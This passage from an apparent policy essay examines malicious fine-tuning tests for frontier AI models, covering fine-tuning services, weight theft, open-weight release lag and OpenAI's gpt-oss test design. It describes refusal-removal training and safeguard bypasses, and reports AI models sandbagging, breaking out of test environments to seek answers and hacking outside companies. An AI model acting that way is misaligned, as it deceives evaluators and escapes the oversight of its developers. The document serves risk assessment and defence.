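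Public lists may not show private arrangements, such as a custom model trained for one large customer under contract. OpenAI's wind-down schedule covers only self-serve fine-tuning. An evaluator should therefore ask the developer whether any customer or partner can have the model fine-tuned, and on what terms.

### Testing through the service

If customers can fine-tune a model, testers should do so through the same service, with its screening switched on. They should use an ordinary customer account, and the staff who review suspicious jobs should not know which account it is. If the provider exempts the testers from its checks, they will learn more about the model but less about what a customer could do with it.

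Testers should try both anti-refusal training and domain training, using the strongest method and settings that customers can choose. A rejected dataset, which would be an obstacle in a malicious fine-tuning test, is a result here, so testers should report how many jobs the provider stopped before training, how many finished models it blocked and how many it let through. They should then measure the dangerous capabilities of the models that got through, with the product's usual filters on, and compare them with the original model's.

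If the provider blocks every job the testers submit, a more skilled customer might still get through its screening. If some jobs get through and the trained models score no higher than the original, that is better evidence that the service adds little danger. If a trained model crosses a capability threshold, the developer should restrict the service or apply the safeguards required at that threshold. It could withdraw the training method responsible, or limit it to approved customers, as Microsoft does with GPT-5.

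Gemini 3.8 Flash would make a good test case. Google sells a version with extra training for cybersecurity, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, only to customers on an approved list. Since November 20, other customers have been able to fine-tune the ordinary 3.8 Flash. Testers could measure how much of the gap between the two models a customer can close by fine-tuning. If customers can close most of it, the approved list offers much less protection than it seems to.

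Testers can skip this work if a thorough malicious fine-tuning test finds that *F* is below the danger threshold, because *C* must then be below it too. The service may still weaken the model's refusals, which a safeguard test should check.

### When no service exists

If neither the developer nor a partner lets customers fine-tune a model, fine-tuning services give testers no reason to include fine-tuning in their tests. Customers seem to have no way to fine-tune Claude Fable 5.2, the Gemini 4 models or GPT-6.2 Astra, unless private arrangements exist. Testers might still need to fine-tune these models because they could be stolen or later released openly.

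A developer that doesn't offer fine-tuning for a model can quickly start. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, 2026, and opened supervised fine-tuning for it 11 weeks later. It released a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash less than four weeks after releasing the model. An assessment of that model that left out fine-tuning because no service existed could have been out of date within a month.

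The assessment should therefore state that it assumes there is no fine-tuning service, and the developer should run the omitted fine-tuning test before letting any customer train the model. OpenAI's provision for reassessing a model when it enables fine-tuning should also apply when a partner opens a service or an existing service adds a stronger training method. For example, a test of supervised fine-tuning would provide little evidence of what a customer could achieve with reinforcement fine-tuning.

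## Theft of the weights as a reason to test

A developer can stop its customers from fine-tuning a model, but it can't stop someone who has stolen the weights. The developer's filters and monitoring wouldn't cover the stolen copy either. The argument for testing with theft in mind is that, because someone could steal the weights, testers should measure the most dangerous model a thief could make by fine-tuning them.

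Stolen weights come without the server-side safeguards, which is the least controversial part of the argument. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report, says that the two have identical weights and that Fable 5 just has more classifiers around it. Anyone who copied the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5 as well.

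It is harder to say how likely theft is, what a thief could do with the weights, and whether the people able to steal them would gain much.

### Attackers and security levels

Developers and researchers often describe weight security using terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024). Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed more than 30 experts, including government security specialists and AI company staff. They sorted attacks into five classes by the resources and skill behind them, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably stop attacks of the matching class and all weaker ones.

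| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
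| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states, in a handful of operations |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises RAND's example of an attack in the SL2 row. In that example, one person with good security skills has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. At SL4, the attackers include states that can run such operations more than 100 times a year.

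RAND's experts largely agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

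A developer's claim that its weights are secure is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies which attackers they are secure against. SL2, for instance, doesn't cover insiders, and RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

### Whom developers expect to keep out

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts 11 developers whose policies have provisions on weight security. These provisions can be weak. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI requires security controls for its High models, but Nevo found no commitment to a concrete measure or benchmark, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly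 more likely.

Anthropic has been more specific about the attackers it has in mind. Its ASL-3 security standard, which it applies to its most capable models, originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. In May 2025 the company widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

By August 2026, Anthropic was describing the standard as protection against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the standard doesn't cover states using new combinations of unknown software flaws, and that Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet keep them out. The company lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. It has redacted its caveats on six of them without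 identifying which, so an outsider can't tell how well the controls work.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives an independent estimate that frontier companies are at roughly SL3. This is close to Anthropic's own description, except that SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders. If both are about right, capable states and skilled employees are the most likely to succeed in stealing weights today.

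Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder, for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison as developers verify customers more strictly and make their models harder to imitate.

Developers are also working on stronger protection. Anthropic reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, that it has been building prototypes of its main systems under extreme security practices. Most of this work measured how the practices affected productivity and did not include equally strong physical security. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, though in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. A first version of the *SL5 Standard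 for AI Security* has also appeared, so data centre builders at least have a target.

For now, a determined state could probably steal a frontier model's weights, though that doesn't mean any state has. No developer has publicly claimed that its models are safe from such a theft.

### The public record

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both models were far weaker than today's. There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model.

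The absence of a public report is weak evidence that a model's weights haven't been stolen. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. These intrusions usually last for years before anyone finds them. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

Some incidents that people treat as thefts of a model, most commonly distillation, don't involve taking its weights. A company that distils a model sends it many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, US agencies reported that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models in this way since late 2024 (OffSeq, *US says Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others,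 of copying its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026). A distilled model may be dangerous, but its weights are different, so testers would have to fine-tune that model, not the original, to find out what someone could train it to do.

Stolen credentials are also different from stolen weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to its systems and used models outside their assigned work. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks with its blocking classifiers for biology turned off, but nobody took the weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could send prompts to the model, so testing a low-refusal version would cover most of what they could have done. In 2023 a hacker reportedly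 broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole private information about its technology. Such information could help a rival build a model, but it doesn't give them a finished one to retrain.

The incidents of July 2026 involved models acting outside their test environments. The Hugging Face breach happened when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability searched for the answers online (OpenAI, 2026). Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that weights left the company. Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

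Anthropic's case was similar. In an August 10 letter, members of the US Congress asked the company about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The complaint was about what the models did to those companies, and there is no public sign that Anthropic's weights left the company either. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar criticised Anthropic for not fully answering several questions, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

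OpenAI's models started in what the company calls a highly isolated environment and moved through its research network until they reached a machine with internet access. A human intruder with similar tools might have got as far. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether any weights were within reach, so the incident is only modest evidence that a thief could have stolen them.

### Running and retraining a stolen model

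According to RAND, someone who has a usable copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit) and computing power to run the model. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so generating a billion tokens would have cost less than $5,000.

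Large models need a lot of hardware. RAND assumes that a frontier model takes up terabytes of storage. If a model takes up one terabyte and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a thief needs at least 13 chips just to hold it. That is more chips than most individuals could own, but a criminal group could rent them. By comparison, RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

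Retraining a model takes more computing resources than running it. Updating every weight usually requires several times as much memory, though a thief could train an adapter instead, as commercial services do. Training the model to stop refusing requests takes few resources with either method. Training it in a specialist field is harder, because that requires suitable data, a way to score the model's answers, and people who understand both machine learning and the field.

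Some people who steal a model could not reach *F*, the best score an attacker could get with domain training. For example, a disgruntled employee might know how to train the model but lack the computers, and a criminal gang might have money but no biologists.

A developer at SL3 should be able to keep out most gangs, which leaves states as the main outside threat. Theft becomes less likely, but the remaining thieves are the ones best able to spend months on domain training. A developer that relies on good security should therefore assume a more skilled and better-funded trainer in its tests than a developer with poor security would, so SL3 protection doesn't justify a short, low-budget test.

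### Who would gain

Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 gives the best reason to worry less about theft. The people who would benefit most from a model's help with biological or chemical weapons have low to medium resources and, in the wording Zhang quotes, "are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" even at the level of a crime syndicate. A lone extremist might learn a lot from a model trained in virology but has little chance of stealing one. A state could steal it, but one with a weapons programme already employs virologists.

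The argument works fairly well for models that help beginners make known weapons, but less well for stronger models. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme may be short of the expertise that a model can supply, and its government may have competent hackers.

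The argument is even weaker in cybersecurity. DeepMind names well-resourced state actors among the attackers that concern it there. Intelligence agencies already hack routinely, and a model that finds unknown flaws in software would let them do more of it.

The value of stolen weights to a state also depends on what it could get without stealing. According to Zhang, the research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a thief gains a temporary lead. Six months could still matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where an attacker might use the stolen model before defenders have fixed the flaws it can find.

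DeepMind's argument also assumes that the thief keeps the model. Weights are files, so whoever steals them can sell them or give them to an allied armed group. An employee of the thief could leak them, or another group could steal them from the thief, whose security may be worse than the original developer's. The lone extremist could then get the model without knowing how to hack.

A state that stole a model's weights would have good reasons to prevent a public leak, because a leak would end its advantage over rivals and someone might turn the model against it. The weights probably wouldn't leak straight away, but no one could be sure of that, and the developer would have no influence over it. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so even a theft by someone with no use for the weights creates a lasting risk.

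### Why good security doesn't replace the test

Even a developer that protects its weights well needs to test what a thief could do with them, because it needs the result to decide how much protection is enough. OpenAI's 2023 framework used pre-mitigation scores for this purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how much can depend on the result. The company recommends different security for models above different capability thresholds:

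- If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, developers should take precautions against opportunistic theft of its weights.
- If a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, security should be roughly at SL4.
- If a model can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, Anthropic again suggests roughly SL4, and adds that even the company's own chief executive should not be able to misuse the model.

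These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. For the weapons thresholds, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under its earlier, stricter policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

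A wrong test result could leave a model's weights underprotected. Suppose testers prompt a low-refusal model and find that it can help a beginner but can't replace a leading weapons expert. Domain training would make it able to replace the expert, but nobody has tried. The developer would then protect the weights mainly against opportunistic thieves, although Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for a model with its true abilities. RAND's benchmark for SL4 is considerably stricter than the one for SL3. It has four independent layers of security instead of two and relies on hardware to enforce the most important restrictions.

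Anthropic also writes that security at the SL4 thresholds must prevent harm through unauthorised access, "including via stolen or modified model weights". A developer that accepts this requirement needs to know what a modified model could do.

A developer could avoid the test by assuming the worst and giving every new model the strongest protection available. RAND allows for this when it suggests applying security measures by default to risky models that nobody has assessed. This would be sensible if the strongest protection were good enough and practical, but nobody has SL5, and RAND's experts expected some SL4 measures to reduce productivity and make collaboration harder. Developers will be reluctant to accept these drawbacks for a model that may not need the protection. They would also still have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to keep under the security they have.

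A developer that gets a test result a week before release can't reach SL4 in time. RAND expects some of the more demanding measures to take years, because they involve redesigning data centres. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) notes that someone can steal a model as soon as it exists, even if the developer never releases it. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread use inside the company and forecasting what future models will be able to do.

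This suggests running fine-tuning tests early on one model in a generation and using the measured gain from domain training to plan security for its successors. If the result came late, the developer could still reduce the number of copies and of people with access to them, or delay making the model available at more data centres. Nevo has proposed small, highly secure pilot facilities that could also be used in an emergency to house models that turn out after training to need more protection.

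### Hardening the weights

If developers could make a model resist retraining, a thief would gain much less, and the case for a fine-tuning test would weaken. Researchers have proposed many such defences. Some are meant to keep a model from learning harmful behaviour, and others to make it lose its general abilities when someone tries to teach it such behaviour.

So far, most defences against harmful fine-tuning only slow an attacker down. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defences and tested six of them on four small open-weight models by running the harmful training for longer. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at the start. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the models, and in some runs the model became less capable as it became more harmful. Earlier work had found that two well-known defences could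 fail after minor changes to the training set-up.

O'Brien and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2025 when they removed dangerous biological material from a model's training data, which left less hidden knowledge for an attacker to revive. But an attacker with enough expert material can still try to teach the model what it missed, and a developer can't easily apply the method to a model it has already trained.

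Most of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues studied are designed to stop a model from learning to comply with harmful requests. They may do little against domain training on ordinary science or computer security problems. A developer that relies on hardened weights should therefore have testers try both kinds of training, and continue well beyond the amount the defence was designed to withstand.

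## Later release of the weights as a reason to test

The possibility of later open release gives two reasons to run fine-tuning tests on closed models. First, the developer may later publish the tested model's weights. Second, open-weight models usually catch up with closed ones within months, so what a closed model can do after fine-tuning now may show what the public will soon be able to get from another company's open-weight model.

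### Closed models that later became open

xAI has released two of its older Grok models in this way. It launched Grok-1 in November 2023 and published the weights in March 2024. Grok 2 came out in August 2024 and its weights followed a year later. xAI doesn't appear to have published new dangerous-capability tests with either release. It has kept some later models closed, as a 2026 table by Epoch AI lists Grok 3 mini, Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 Beta as available only through an API or a hosted product.

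Chinese developers now release weights much sooner after launch. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights on August 28. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, after removing cyberattack material from the training data, and released the weights 12 days later (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

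Z.ai described its two extra weeks as a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), but the reported statement doesn't mention retraining the model as an attacker would. The licence explicitly allows fine-tuning. A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Stronger safeguards might not have lasted anyway, since Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

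GLM-5.3 also shows how much a model can change with further training. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released openly in June. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, which comes after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Cornelißen (2026), in an article also called *GLM-5.3*, compares the two models' cybersecurity scores. The score rose from 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks.

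Someone who tested GLM-5.2 only by prompting it could have badly underestimated how capable its base model could become with more training. But Z.ai has far more data and skill than most attackers, and it trained GLM-5.3 on general coding as well as security. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is therefore better evidence of what a leading lab could add than of what a criminal group could.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear never to have published the weights of a leading model that they first sold as closed. OpenAI did publish the weights of gpt-oss, but it built gpt-oss for open release. Later release is therefore a reason to test these three companies' closed models only because their policy could change. Z.ai and Moonshot already release weights later as a normal practice.

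### Whether the test can wait

One objection to the release argument is that a developer can run the test when it decides to publish the weights, as OpenAI's current framework allows. Testing every closed model at launch would take skilled staff and computing power, even though most of those models will never become open.

One reply is that no one can undo a release of weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because people already have copies of the weights and were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

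Published weights can't be recalled, which is a good reason to test a model before publishing them, but the developer can wait to run the test until it is considering release.

A better reply is that a test done under pressure to release may be rushed. Once a developer has promised a release date for the weights, customers and investors expect them, and a bad result is expensive. Z.ai announced its two-week timetable before it had finished the extra evaluation. Two weeks is little time to collect training data, try several training runs and measure the results, and leaves almost none to fix what the testers find. A developer that plans to publish the weights within weeks should therefore do the fine-tuning test before the closed launch.

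The closed period can be useful if the developer leaves the release date open. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which a developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and can still change its safeguards or release plans.

For a model like Grok 2, whose weights were released a year after launch, waiting to test seems better than testing at launch. Attackers' training methods improve over a year, so an early result would be out of date. Releasing the weights may also add little to what attackers already have. On Epoch AI's general index, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scores 129, while Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3, from July 2025, scores 145. By the time xAI published Grok 2's weights, people who wanted to retrain a model for harmful purposes probably had better ones to start from.

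The release argument is therefore strongest when a developer releases a model's weights before open-weight rivals would have matched the model. How long rivals take to match it also determines how much notice an early warning could give.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of the lag differ mainly in the abilities they compare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates since 2025, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise its latest estimate for cybersecurity in *The Epoch Brief*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also measures hacking ability. Raschka (2026) compares general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

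| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index of ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Index of cybersecurity ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index of ability | 93 days for the best open-weight model; 177 days for the best American one |

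Most of these lags are shorter than the six months to a year that Zhang cited. In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shortened by the following summer.

Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat the leading open-weight model's score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, and it was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The 64-day figure matters more to someone preparing defences, because it is the time from the first public closed model at that level to the first one anyone could download.

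The same adjustment shortens Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber index, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. GPT-5.4 came out on March 5 and GPT-5.5 on April 23, so GLM-5.3 was roughly four to six months behind when its weights appeared.

### Why dangerous abilities may lag by more or less

Open-weight models may do better on well-known tests than in real use. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged closed models by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on material similar to a public test, or accidentally on the test itself, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what the model could do in an unfamiliar network.

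Safeguards can also make closed models look weaker than they are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that one popular index scored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks, which can hand some requests to another model. Such comparisons may make open models' lag in underlying ability look too short. Comparing publicly available models may have the same effect because, as Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

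Other errors make the lag look too long. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker would make that effort, and could also train the model further in the relevant domain. The lag between a prompted closed model and a retrained open-weight one could therefore be much shorter than in the table, or zero.

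The lag also varies between skills that sound alike. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed them at exploiting flaws, so defenders would have had some lead time on exploitation but none on the skill CyberGym tests. AISI found that on short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on a simulated 32-step attack it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

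An attacker only needs a model that is good enough for a particular attack, even if it is weaker than frontier models. GLM-5.3 still scores below Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index, but Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes.

These cybersecurity results don't show how far open-weight models lag in biology. AISI warns against extending its findings to other abilities, and the general indexes don't measure help with weapons. An early warning about biology would therefore come with a much less certain date for when open-weight models would catch up.

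### The early-warning argument

Testing a closed model with prompting gives some idea of what open-weight models will be able to do when they catch up. But people can retrain open-weight models, so the closed model's best score from prompting (*P*) may underestimate what they can do. The best score an attacker could get from the closed model with domain training (*F*) is closer to what governments and defenders need to know.

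This forecast assumes that two models with similar scores benefit about equally from domain training, which may not be true. A model like GLM-5.3, which practised security tasks during post-training, might gain less from further practice than a general model with the same score. Testers can treat the closed model's result as a rough forecast and check it when the open-weight model is released.

The warning lasts for the lag minus the time testers take to publish their result after the closed model's launch, so slow testing can make it short. With Kimi's 64-day lag, a two-month test that started at launch would have given about four days' notice. With a six-month lag, the same test would give four months. Starting before launch can lengthen the warning, which is a reason to give testers early access.

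Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview suggests that a few months can be useful to defenders. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it restricted access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks. AISI calls this interval "preparation time".

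However, Anthropic discovered the danger without a malicious fine-tuning test, so the case supports early warning in general more than it supports fine-tuning tests. Fine-tuning would help if it revealed an ability that prompting missed, because defenders could then prepare for a danger they would otherwise learn about only after an open release.

Waiting for a release decision does not work here because the company that tests the closed model is usually not the one that publishes the open-weight model, and it may hear of the decision at the same time as everyone else. Governments could test each open-weight model as it appears, as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already do. These tests give a more direct answer, but usually after people have downloaded the weights.

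One thorough test per generation, on a model near the frontier, could inform every government and every defender. Since most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, it is reasonable for governments to help pay for the test and to receive the results. They could add it to reviews they already run. The White House, for example, has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed frontier models for cyber risk, but as of August it did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Including fine-tuning tests in those reviews would give officials at least some notice of what open models may soon be able to do.

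A firm promise never to publish a model's weights greatly weakens the release argument. Some risk remains because a company can change its policy or owners, but a developer could address this by promising to run a fine-tuning test before any release. Neither promise affects the early-warning argument, because Z.ai or Moonshot could still publish a model that can do the same things as Claude, which Anthropic keeps closed.

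## How a fine-tuning test of a frontier model is run

The most fully documented malicious fine-tuning test is the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. Testers could follow the same steps with a closed model, but a mistake at almost any step can produce a score that understates the risk.

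### Choosing the attacker and the budget

Testers first decide what kind of attacker to imitate. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a good system for reinforcement learning (learning from scored attempts), the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further.

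In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model, Meta assumed a much weaker attacker, one who is not an expert in developing language models. It therefore left out malicious fine-tuning, though it intends to explore it in future assessments. That assumption is hard to defend for an open release, because a single expert can retrain the model and post the result for everyone else. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

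The attacker that testers imitate should be at least as strong as the people the result is meant to cover. METR, which reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss test, gives the example of a biology start-up with more resources that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights. Even OpenAI's definition of the attacker leaves that case out. Testers should write down a description of the attacker before they begin training, because otherwise they may be tempted to describe whatever attacker their schedule allowed them to imitate.

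### Choosing the starting model

OpenAI fine-tuned a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, which had similar capabilities to the version it released. Testers will often have to use a near-final checkpoint, since waiting for the finished model would delay the release. They should then compare the checkpoint with the finished model on some quick evaluations. If the finished model does clearly better, the fine-tuning result is out of date.

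Testers could also start from the base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant or refuse requests. This doesn't reliably prevent refusals. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes trained several base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics examples, and some still often refused harmful requests.

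Testers can rehearse on a smaller model first. OpenAI tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, one of its closed models, and showed outside reviewers the preliminary results. A rehearsal can expose faults in the training data or the evaluations, but the smaller model's scores cannot replace those of the model under test.

### Removing refusals

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss anti-refusal training until it refused almost no unsafe prompts. The model kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Testers should measure refusals and general ability before and after this training because, as Zloczower and colleagues point out, an attacker wants a model that complies and is still useful. If the training has damaged the model's general ability, a low biology score is weak evidence of what a more careful attacker would get.

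Testers need to read a sample of the model's failed attempts, because some refusals are easy to miss. When Meta gave the released gpt-oss-120b a set of hacking puzzles, the model sometimes offered general advice on solving a puzzle instead of attempting it. A count of explicit refusals would have missed these responses, which Meta calls "soft refusals" and thinks may have contributed to the model's score of zero on the hardest puzzles. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss never refused in their cybersecurity evaluations, but the evaluations were different, so both findings may be right.

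A compliant model may also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined helpful-only versions of three closed Claude models. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful prompts. When given a goal that a high score would threaten, the helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged on simple arithmetic much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5 did. Training a consistent character into helpful-only models could fix several of their other faults, but one form of that training made sandbagging more common.

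To check for sandbagging, testers can compare the fine-tuned model with the original on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. An unexplained drop in performance could mean either that fine-tuning damaged the model or that the model is sandbagging, and testers should find out which before they trust any low score.

### Training for the domain

OpenAI trained gpt-oss in each domain with the reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models. For biology, the model practiced web research and trained on public and in-house specialist material. Early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team added material to address that weakness. For cybersecurity, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find hidden text.

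Too little training is probably the most dangerous error, because it makes the model look safe. If the score on fresh questions is still rising when training stops, testers have not found the model's limit. If the score never rises, the model may already have been near its limit, or the training may have been poor. Testers can tell which by training the model the same way on a harmless skill they know it can learn.

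In the cybersecurity half of the gpt-oss study, training improved the score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. Other training and sampling methods added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues argue that the model had already been trained extensively to work with tools, and that most of its failures were general ones, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. But they acknowledge that their training set was small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Z.ai later got much larger cybersecurity gains from more post-training on the base model behind GLM-5.2. The small gain in the gpt-oss study is therefore decent evidence about a few hundred puzzles, but weaker evidence about what a larger training programme could have achieved.

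Biology scores rose substantially, but most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. Prompting a helpful-only gpt-oss with good web access might have come close to the final result.

Testers also have to keep evaluation questions out of the training data. OpenAI trained on the easier and uncategorised hacking puzzles, used a separate public set called Cybench to decide when to stop training, and saved the professional puzzles for the final evaluation. For one biology evaluation, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols from their own lab work that weren't available online.

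If test questions leak into the fine-tuned model's training data, its score will be too high, which causes a false alarm. A leak into the comparison model's training data is worse, because it makes the fine-tuned model look safer than it is.

### Giving the model its tools

Testers should give the model the tools an attacker would have. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser for the biology tests, and a browser and a command line with security software for the cybersecurity tests. But OpenAI used basic scaffolds, and a determined attacker might have got more from gpt-oss with better ones. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did better when the scaffold helped them track their progress and delegate tasks to copies of themselves.

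If a model rarely uses a tool it has been given, the test may be understating what an attacker could do with it. Even after training with the browser, gpt-oss didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts at hacking puzzles, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. It also misinterpreted time limits and made formatting errors when calling tools. Some of these failures may reflect the model's limits, but testers should fix any that a competent attacker could fix in an afternoon.

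Web access also lets a model look up the answers. OpenAI blocked sites with published solutions, as well as pages containing a puzzle's answer or its distinctive name, and observed no cheating. The Hugging Face breach showed that a blocklist is no longer enough for the strongest models. Testers can instead provide saved copies of permitted pages in an offline environment.

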